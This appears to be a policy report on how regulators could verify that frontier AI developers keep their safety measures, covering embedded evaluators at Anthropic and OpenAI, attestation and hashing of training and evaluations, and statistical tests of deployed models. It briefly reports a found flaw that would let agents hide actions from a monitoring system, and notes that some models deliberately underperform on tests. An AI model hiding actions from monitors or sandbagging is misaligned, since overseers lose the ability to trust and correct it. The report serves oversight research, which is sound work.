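METR carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to 4o4 AI's *Red-teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, a summary of METR's account, Anthropic has since patched some of them, and METR did not think any severely undermined the company's major claims.

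METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, separately from their inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the details. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The two worked under escort, on OpenAI-issued computers that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let agents hide many of their actions from the monitoring system.

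OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose those redactions on their own authority. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

These flaws do not prove neglect, because a company can maintain a control in good faith and still overlook a weakness in it. It becomes neglect if the company learns of the weakness and doesn't repair it. For a regulator, the most important gap in the exercise is therefore the unverified patches. The researchers could have verified them on a second visit, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators test whether repairs continue to work. The findings also apply only to the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and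 OpenAI was already expanding it while the researchers were there.

### Longer stays at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with the evaluator METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

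Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier. Because evaluators' powers differ so much, a regulator would need to know an evaluator's tier before giving any weight to its favourable review.

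OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the organisations' tasks.

- Apollo Research will send six people to investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
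- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Within that run it can decide for itself what to look for.
- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests of a model's alignment after training are good enough.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models during training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

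METR may also test OpenAI's monitoring system again. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the scope of this second assessment was still under discussion. The same article says that Transluce plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. This study may come closest to checking for neglect, because a company that runs every required test but ignores the results has in effect dropped the safety measure.

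Several researchers said that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI staff's messages on Slack. This seriously limits their ability to find neglect, because employees are more likely to mention a skipped test in a message to a colleague than in a formal report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

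OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A company spokesperson also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list.

METR's terms at Anthropic differ considerably from Apollo Research's at OpenAI. The table compares both with what Charnock and colleagues recommend, and draws on CNA, Mowshowitz, Boise State Public Radio and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

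| | Recommendation | METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Apollo Research at OpenAI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Talking to staff | The same access as employees who do similar work | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; substantive talks with others need OpenAI's involvement |
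| Publication | A detailed report at least every three months | METR publishes its own assessments and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports |
| Redaction | Only narrowly defined sensitive information; the evaluator says whether a redaction affects the conclusions | Only narrowly defined categories; METR can dispute a redaction in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

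If OpenAI neglected its safety measures, one of Apollo's terms could limit what the public learns about it. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a test. If Apollo then finds a gap in the records, it can report the gap. If it finds nothing either way, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that fact and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would learn that something was in dispute, but perhaps not what the engineer said.

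The rule reasonably protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, since an employee who thinks a test was skipped may not know that a colleague ran it elsewhere. But skipped tests and lapsed controls often leave few records, so a finding of neglect may depend more than other findings on what people say.

### Duration, surprise and escalation

A developer that knows the date of a visit can restore missing safeguards beforehand. It can switch a filter back on in minutes, but would find it much harder to create convincing records of an evaluation it should have run five months earlier. Unannounced visits are therefore most useful for checking measures that a company can restore quickly, such as filters, access controls and the staffing of a monitoring team.

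Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators could visit unannounced, at the developer's request, at regular intervals, or after an event such as an incident. They recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. An evaluator who is always present has less need for surprise visits, provided she can inspect any system without asking first. Where continuous assessment isn't feasible yet, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic visits of flexible length as a stopgap. With a fixed end date, an evaluator may not have time to investigate a problem she finds late in the visit.

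Evaluators also need someone to report serious problems to. Charnock and colleagues propose making one senior employee responsible for the company's response and having the company publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As embedded assessments mature, the worst cases would go to a government body if these steps failed.

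This order suits a company that wants to correct its mistakes, but it suits a licensing regulator less well because the regulator would hear about neglect last. A licence could instead require evaluators to report any missing measure to the regulator at once, though employees might then become more guarded in what they tell the evaluators.

### Trade secrets, cost and independence

Developers worry most about their trade secrets. Before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, it and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to an earlier Reuters report that CNA cites. The same information can be both valuable to a competitor and relevant to a model's risks. A detailed record of a training run, for instance, would help a rival copy the method and help an auditor see which safety steps the developer left out.

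Charnock and colleagues think that having evaluators work on site lets the developer protect sensitive systems with physical controls that would be impossible in a remote assessment, but also makes evaluators more likely to come across secrets unrelated to their work. To reduce that risk, the developer can supervise them, seat them away from unrelated teams, limit what they take out of the building, vet them, and bar them by contract from joining a competitor for some time afterwards.

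Another option, proposed by Apollo Research, is for a third party to review the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. This keeps the material secret, but readers have to trust the evaluator because they can't check the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material for auditors when it is too sensitive to share with them directly.

Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If the developer saw the questions, it could train its model on them, and a good score would then mean little.

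Developers also fear that an assessment will uncover improprieties and damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle publication, redaction and court demands for the evaluators' material. A regulator should be careful about how far it accommodates this fear, because it wants the assessment to uncover improprieties.

Assessments take engineers away from other work, but this problem is easier to deal with. Standard contracts would save months of negotiation, and a dedicated liaison could coordinate the evaluators' requests.

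Capacity may limit evaluators more than money does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners that regulators station permanently in large banks, and Krell replied that those banks get teams of examiners and rotating staff. Six people who have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests will leave much of that material unread. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes the supply of outside assessors as "relatively nascent".

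Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which also raises doubts about the evaluators' independence. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies do give it access and free use of their models. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

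Some evidence suggests that an evaluator can criticise a developer it depends on for access. Anthropic gave METR confidential material for a review of its February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. However, accusing a company of dropping a required safeguard might strain the relationship more than criticising its argument.

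Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

### Checking security controls

Security lapses don't show up in a model or its answers, so unless an employee reports them or a theft occurs, a regulator can find them only by having someone inspect the controls.

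An inspector might begin with the list of people who can access the model weights and ask why each of them needs to. She could then use a test account to try something the controls should block, such as copying a large file to an outside computer. If the attempt fails, she can check whether it set off an alarm and how long somebody took to respond. This tests the staff as well as the software, whereas the configuration records could look fine even if nobody was there to respond to the alarm.

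The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI show that the method works, at least for agent monitoring. Within a few weeks, three researchers in total found weaknesses that two well-funded companies had missed. But neither exercise set out to test how well the company protects its model weights from theft. Charnock and colleagues leave that subject for later assessments, and OpenAI's November agreements focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. Embedded evaluators may therefore have hardly examined weight security, the measure that most needs an on-site inspector.

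### When access depends on consent

All these assessments took place because a developer agreed to them. Such access can be fragile, as the experience of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. AISI is a government body that tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements.

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI a chance to test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director told a parliamentary committee in writing that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The institute was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

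Later that month, the Trump administration asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. So even a willing developer may be unable to keep its promise of access if its own government objects.

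The restriction seems to have been short-lived. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a report in The Telegraph on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the same month that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. He added in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

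Voluntary access also gives regulators a skewed picture of the industry. A developer that knows its controls have lapsed has more reason to refuse an assessment than one whose controls are intact, so the companies that volunteer may have better controls than average. But a refusal is weak evidence of neglect, because a careful company might turn down an assessment to protect its secrets.

Legal powers would help with this. The EU's AI Office already has some under the AI Act. Illinois' SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. A licensing regulator could require developers to give auditors access as a condition of approval, and suspend the approval of any that refused. It could also appoint the auditors itself, rather than have developers hire them as SB 315 does.

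## Proving that required steps were taken during training

A skipped evaluation leaves no mark on the finished model, so the regulator has to work from records, but it doesn't have to examine all of them closely. Suppose a licence requires an evaluation at each of 20 checkpoints. After the run, an auditor picks three of the evaluations at random and asks for full evidence on each: the saved checkpoint, the questions, the model's answers, the scores and the computing logs. If the developer ran only five evaluations, the chance that all three picks were run is 5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18, or about 1%, so the auditor has about a 99% chance of finding at least one gap. If the developer skipped only two, the chance that the picks miss both is 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18, or about 72%, so the auditor has only about a 28% chance of finding a gap.

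An auditor who checks a small sample of the required tests will probably notice if a developer skipped most of them, but could easily miss one or two omissions. If the developer skipped two of 20 required tests, the auditor would have to check 14 to have at least a 90% chance of catching it, which would save little work compared with checking all 20.

These figures assume that the developer can't make up records afterwards. If it can, it might wait to hear which three evaluations the auditor wants, run them on the old checkpoints and backdate the results. If the forgeries were good enough, the auditor would catch nothing, however many records she examined. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this, but each secures a different part of the record, so a regulator would probably need more than one.

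### Lodging a fingerprint of each checkpoint

The cheapest protection available to a regulator uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

1. The developer saves a checkpoint, computes its hash and sends the hash to the regulator the same day. The checkpoint itself stays with the developer.
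2. The developer runs the evaluation and sends a hash of the full record, including the questions, answers, settings and scores.
3. After the deadline, the regulator draws some evaluations at random and asks for the files behind their hashes.
4. The auditor recomputes the hashes and compares them with the ones on file.

Cryptographers call this kind of hash "binding", because the developer can't later produce a different file that matches it. A match proves that the file existed on the day the regulator received the hash and that nobody has altered it since. If no hash arrives by the deadline, the regulator knows at once that something is missing, without taking a sample.

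A hash of a model's test answers doesn't prove that the answers are real. A developer could invent them and submit the hash on time. To check, an auditor can put the same questions to the saved checkpoint and see whether it gives similar answers. To pass that check, a developer would have to get the answers from the model, which is much of the work of running the test.

The verifier should also make the draw only after the developer has committed to its records. If the developer in the example above knew the three picks in advance, it could run those three evaluations and skip the other 17. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for verifying scientific training runs, the trainer submits its hashes at the end of each pass through the data. The verifier then chooses which stretches of training to check, using a random number that did not exist earlier, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.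 *OVIG* (2026) follows the same order so that a trainer can't alter its records after learning which ones the verifier will open.

*SciCheck* combines many hashes into one, called a Merkle root, so the regulator doesn't have to store a separate hash for every file. The trainer can later reveal a single file and prove that it belonged to the set. A developer can also link its records in a chain, as in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), where each hash depends on all the earlier entries. Changing an entry from March would invalidate every hash since March. The developer could still rebuild the chain in secret, so it has to give the latest hash to an outsider from time to time.

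### Tying the checkpoints to the real training run

A dishonest developer might train a weak decoy model alongside the real one, test the decoy and send the regulator hashes of the decoy's checkpoints. To rule this out, the regulator needs evidence that the hashed checkpoints led to the model it approved.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early scheme for checking large training runs. Software built into each AI chip would pause the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory and record a hash of it. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in different weights just beforehand. The developer would also keep a "training transcript" of the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, and would have to give inspectors a transcript that accounts for every hash they find. Governments would track who owns the chips so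 that nobody could train on unregistered ones.

Inspectors would visit only a sample of the chips. For a run that lasts as long as the interval between inspections, Shavit's formula for the sample size s simplifies to:

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − qr)

Here p is the probability of detection that the inspectors want, q is the share of the developer's chips that the run occupies, and r is the chance that a chip in the run has recorded at least one hash. As with the 20 evaluations, inspectors need a smaller sample when the violation makes up a larger share of the total. For a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a legal limit of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, Shavit estimates that about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run at least twice the limit within 30 days of its end. With a limit of about 10²⁵ operations, the number rises to 771.

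The method is therefore good at detecting secret training but poor at detecting skipped evaluations, because evaluations might occupy only a few chips for an afternoon. It links the checkpoints to the hardware, but that link depends on security features that many chips already sold did not have, as Shavit acknowledged in 2023.

A transcript is useful only if the auditor can tell a true one from a false one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a reliable check as one that accepts an honest transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, rejects any false transcript that a developer could feasibly compute, where both δs are far below one half. The paper does not prove that its own methods meet this standard, and describes them as heuristics.

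One of these methods fixes the order of the training data. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to set the model's starting weights and shuffle the data. If the developer later claims to have used a slightly different dataset, that dataset produces a completely different order, which doesn't fit the checkpoints.

Another method exploits memorisation. For a while after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text unusually well, so the auditor can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer claims to have just used. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, Choi and colleagues could tell when as little as 5% of the reported data had been left out of a stretch of training. The same test might show that a developer had skipped some required safety examples, although they tried it only on ordinary training text.

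If part of the training run looks suspicious, the auditor can restart from the checkpoint before it, train on the data the developer declared, and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. It won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

These tests have two gaps that matter for detecting neglect. The auditor can't check whether the model memorised data she doesn't know about, so a developer could add a modest amount of undeclared data to a few stretches of training without her noticing. The tests also don't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces that data during training and the developer can't hash it in advance. Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so much safety fine-tuning falls outside the method.

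*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system for detecting undeclared training data. It records a fingerprint of the model's weights at every update, links the fingerprints in a signed chain and replays a random 1% of the updates. Replay alone would miss a single altered update 99% of the time, but if 300 updates were altered, it would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. In the paper's tests, the system caught almost every addition, removal or swap of data that was large enough to poison a model.

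The recording program runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer can't forge or modify it. This assumption may be reasonable for the academic research they had in mind, but it is a strong one for a company with many skilled engineers and billions of dollars at stake. The system also covers only training, so a developer could earn a certificate without running any evaluations. The certificate would still help to show that a tested checkpoint was genuine.

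### Making the computing accounts add up

A regulator that knows how many chips a developer has can work out roughly how many operations those chips could perform in a month. The developer would then have to report how all of that capacity was divided among training, evaluations, other research, customers' requests and idle time. If the report covers every chip and counts no hour twice, undeclared work can't have used more than the capacity left unexplained.

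*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design called FlexHEG that would automate this bookkeeping. A separate processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, would count operations and prevent double counting. It could also help a developer prove that it had not done something. The design still needs research and development, according to the survey.

An auditor cannot detect a skipped evaluation from total computing use alone, because evaluations use so little computation compared with training. For example, a test that generates 100 million tokens (pieces of words) from a model with a trillion parameters takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, at roughly two operations per parameter per token. That is two millionths of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and no meter is exact enough to detect so small a difference. The accounts therefore have to list individual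 jobs, with the hash of the checkpoint that each job loaded, and the auditor has to compare those entries with the evaluation records.

### Having the hardware vouch for a test

Hardware attestation offers more direct evidence that a test took place. Some processors can create a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. The processor hashes the software that starts up in the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key built into the hardware. Outsiders can check the signature with the manufacturer's help.

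Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system of this kind for developers and auditors who don't trust each other.

1. Both sides check the enclave's signature to make sure that it is running the software they agreed on.
2. The developer sends in its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends in the test program and questions. Neither sees the other's material.
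3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that contains hashes of the model, the program and the questions, together with the result. The statement goes into a public log.

The regulator can compare the model's hash in the statement with the hash the developer submitted during training. If they match, the test ran on that checkpoint. After release, users can also check that the model answering them is the one that passed the audit.

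*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proof of evaluation" more formally. The signed statement covers the hashes of the model, the test data, the score and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), along with a separate attestation from the graphics chip. It guarantees that the named evaluation program produced that score from that model and data. The statement also includes a number supplied by whoever requested the test, which stops a developer from passing off an old result as new. A regulator could issue a new number each month and require the signed statement by the month's end, so it would know in which month the test ran.

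The same system can also attest to fine-tuning, by producing a statement that links the original model, the data and the settings to the resulting model. A developer could use this statement to prove that it had done the safety fine-tuning its licence required.

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols. Under their assumptions, a developer could not forge, reuse or alter a statement without the verifier noticing. But those assumptions exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which a developer might be able to carry out if it keeps the machines in its own building. Shavit assumed that an owner with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its attestation, but thought most such attacks would leave visible damage. Even if he is right, inspectors would still have to examine some of the machines to find that damage.

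Everyone also has to trust the hardware manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the model.

A further difficulty is that frontier models are too large for one chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other H100s, while its successor, the B100, encrypts both. The paper could not measure the overhead because no cloud company yet offered the B100 with this encryption. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a working setup for the B100's generation of chips that lets an outsider verify the processor and the graphics chips together. This removes one obstacle to attesting tests of large models,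 though Chantasantitam and colleagues ran their experiments on a single H100.

### Proving a result without trusting the hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, and it relies on mathematics rather than a sealed chip. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one to prove how a secret model scores on an auditor's test. The auditor first chooses what to measure, such as how readily the model refuses. The developer then commits to its weights with a special kind of hash. The auditor reveals the test questions only after that, so the developer can't train the model on those questions. The developer then computes the score and a proof that the committed weights produce it.

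Liang and colleagues put the chance that a false score passes the check at around 1 in 2¹²⁷ for the models they analysed, which had 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. This formal guarantee, called soundness, applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights. Rounding reduces the computation needed for the proof but could shift the score slightly.

Such a proof doesn't show when the developer ran the test. A developer could skip a test due in March, run it in September, and still prove the result. To show that it met the March deadline, it would have to submit the proof by then. A late proof is still useful if the developer committed to the weights in March, because the regulator can choose a new test and learn what the model could do in March.

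### What it costs and how far it scales

| Source | What the method checks | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The developer trained on the data it declared | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any stretches the auditor reruns |
| Liu and Sharma | Each update followed the declared procedure | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
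| Schnabl and colleagues | A test gave a certain result on a certain model | 8 billion, compressed | About 48 times the price per token of an ordinary graphics chip |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | A test gave a certain result on a certain model | 8 billion | 0.9% to 11.2% more time on a standard multiple-choice test |
| Liang and colleagues | A secret model gets a certain score on the auditor's text | 13 billion | 131 seconds to prove 512 tokens |

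The two attestation systems differ so much in cost mainly because Schnabl and colleagues ran their enclave on an ordinary processor, without a graphics chip. Their price table lists 100,000 tokens at $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The 21.7-fold difference they report is between a graphics chip and an ordinary processor without an enclave. They also had to compress the model, which then answered 51.4% of the questions in one test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. An auditor who tests a compressed model may therefore underestimate what the uncompressed one can do.

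Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics chips with enclaves to reduce the overhead to about fivefold. Chantasantitam and colleagues used such a chip and measured a much lower overhead, but they compared their system with a machine already running in its protected mode, so their figures exclude the overhead of that mode. The extra time also becomes a smaller share of the total as tests get longer. It was at most 0.5% for a translation test that took two to four hours, and at most 2.3% for fine-tuning. Dangerous-capability evaluations tend to be long, so overhead is unlikely to be the main objection to attesting them.

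Zero-knowledge proofs are further from practical use. Liang and colleagues estimated how long it would take to prove an evaluation of a 13-billion-parameter model, but they did not prove a complete one. They timed the separate operations on made-up inputs, estimated some of the times from other measurements, and added them up. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, proving a 100-million-token test of that model would keep one chip busy for nearly ten months. A company with thousands of chips could spare that much computing time, but the proof for a frontier model would take much longer.

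Proving a whole training run this way is harder still. According to Liang and colleagues, an earlier system called Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained their small GPT-2 model for 18,000 steps, which would take about six months to prove at that rate. Liu and Sharma say such proofs are usually too slow to be practical, but they cite a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

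All the models in the table are far smaller than frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, 13 times as many as the largest model in the table. Larger models also need more storage. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme for auditing fine-tuning that reduces storage by grouping layers and training steps into blocks and recording only the states at their edges. If these methods can scale up, they could help auditors reach the higher AI Assurance Levels. Developers can already compute simple hashes for a model of any size.

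### A test that ran and a test that was any good

Valid proof that a test was run does not show that the test was thorough. Suppose a regulator has proof that a certain program tested a certain checkpoint in March and that the model failed to carry out a simulated cyberattack. The developer may have given the model one attempt, a vague prompt and no hacking tools. With 50 attempts and the right tools, the same model might have succeeded.

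A regulator can partly solve this by approving the test program in advance, including the prompts, tools and number of attempts. The signed statement contains the program's hash, so the regulator could detect it if a developer cut the attempts from 50 to five. The people who write and approve the program then have to judge what counts as a serious test.

Regulators can't settle every test beforehand. Researchers keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities, so a test program that was thorough in January may be inadequate by June. Some of the most revealing tests have no fixed program, because specialists probe the model by hand and follow up whatever looks promising. A hash can prove that the transcript of a session is unaltered, but not that the specialist was skilled or tried hard.

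Schnabl and colleagues note that some models deliberately underperform. An enclave will still certify such a model's low score. Liang and colleagues also warn against treating their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety.

An auditor who wants to replace a weak test with a better one needs the checkpoint that the weak test was run on. *SciCheck* saves storage by letting the trainer delete the data from every segment of training that the verifier did not select for checking. For a frontier licence, the storage saved would not be worth losing the ability to retest, so the regulator should require developers to keep every checkpoint that was due for an evaluation.

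## Statistical tests of how a deployed model behaves

Once a model is on sale, a regulator can test it without the developer's help by opening a customer account, sending requests and reading the answers. If the regulator also has access to the model it approved, it can send the same requests to both and look for differences. This method is suited to finding neglect that changes the model's answers, such as the removal of safety fine-tuning, which Salvador thought observers might detect with statistics.

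Comparing one answer from each model reveals little about whether the models differ, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. The regulator has to collect many answers from each model and judge whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

### A comparison from start to finish

1. The regulator fixes a list of prompts and keeps it secret from the developer.
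2. It sends the prompts to the approved model and the deployed one, using the same settings for both. One important setting is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.
3. It reduces the answers to a single number, called a statistic, such as the difference between the two models' refusal rates.
4. It sets a false-positive rate, which is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. Researchers often choose 5%.
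5. It works out how large the statistic would get by chance if the models were identical. If identical models would produce a value as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time, the regulator concludes that the models differ.

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. If P is the distribution of the approved model's answers to the prompts and Q is the distribution of the deployed model's answers, the test chooses between two hypotheses:

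H₀: P = Q (the models answer alike)

H₁: P ≠ Q (they do not)

The regulator should choose which statistics to compare before it sees any answers. If an official compared two identical models on 20 unrelated statistics, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the official would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

A test with a low false-positive rate rarely flags honest developers. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects a difference when there is one. A test with low power will usually miss a difference, so a clean result from it provides little evidence that the model is unchanged.

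### How many prompts a refusal test needs

Suppose the regulator writes prompts that the approved model nearly always refuses, such as requests for help with serious crimes. It sends each prompt once to each model and counts the refusals. For a two-sided test (one that looks for a rise as well as a fall) with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the number of prompts it needs per model is roughly

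n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true refusal rates. The 1.96 comes from the false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the power.

If the approved model refuses 98% of the prompts and the deployed one only 90%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.09) / 0.0064, or about 135 prompts per model. One person could send that many in a day. But if refusals fall only to 97.5%, the regulator needs about 13,800 prompts per model. This drop is a sixteenth as large, but it takes about a hundred times as many prompts to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

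If a model receives a million dangerous requests a year, a fall of even half a percentage point in its refusal rate means it answers 5,000 more requests that it should have refused.

A developer could also make a large change hard to see by applying it to only some of its traffic. If it sends one request in ten to a model that refuses 90% of the prompts and the rest to the approved model, the overall refusal rate falls only from 98% to 97.2%. The regulator would then need about 5,700 prompts per model to detect the change, more than 40 times as many as if the developer had replaced the approved model completely.

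Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A regulator that runs the test every month at a 5% false-positive rate has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year about a developer that has changed nothing. It can keep the yearly rate near 5% by making each monthly test stricter, but then it needs about 235 prompts per model each month instead of 135.

Even a well-designed test can produce many false alarms when real changes are rare. If five out of 100 licensed models have changed, a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would flag about four of them, along with about five of the 95 unchanged models. More than half of the alarms would be false, so an alarm is enough reason to investigate a developer but not to fine one.

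### Comparing whole answers

Counting refusals ignores everything else in an answer. A regulator that doesn't know what kind of change to expect can use a statistic that compares the full text. The best-known one for this purpose is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a given prompt, it is

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where y and y′ are two answers from the approved model, z and z′ are two answers from the deployed model, and E means the average over many such pairs. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two answers are. The regulator averages the result over its prompts.

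A simple kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two 50-token answers from the approved model match at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the deployed model. If an answer from one model and an answer from the other match at 15 positions on average, the MMD² is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. If the models were the same, that average would also be 20 and the MMD² would be zero.

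With N answers from each model, the regulator can estimate the MMD² as

[Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)] / [N(N − 1)] − 2 Σ k(yᵢ, zⱼ) / N²

The first two sums leave out comparisons of an answer with itself. To find out how large the estimate gets by chance, the regulator can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recompute the estimate, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original estimate, the regulator concludes that the models differ.

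*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to chatbots to test whether companies that host other developers' models serve them unaltered. The test used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text as prompts for the model to continue, an average of ten answers per prompt from each model, and a 5% false-positive rate.

They first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some were quantized, meaning the weights were stored with fewer digits to save memory. Others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in their output. The test's median power, or chance of detecting an alteration, was 77.4%, but the test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization.

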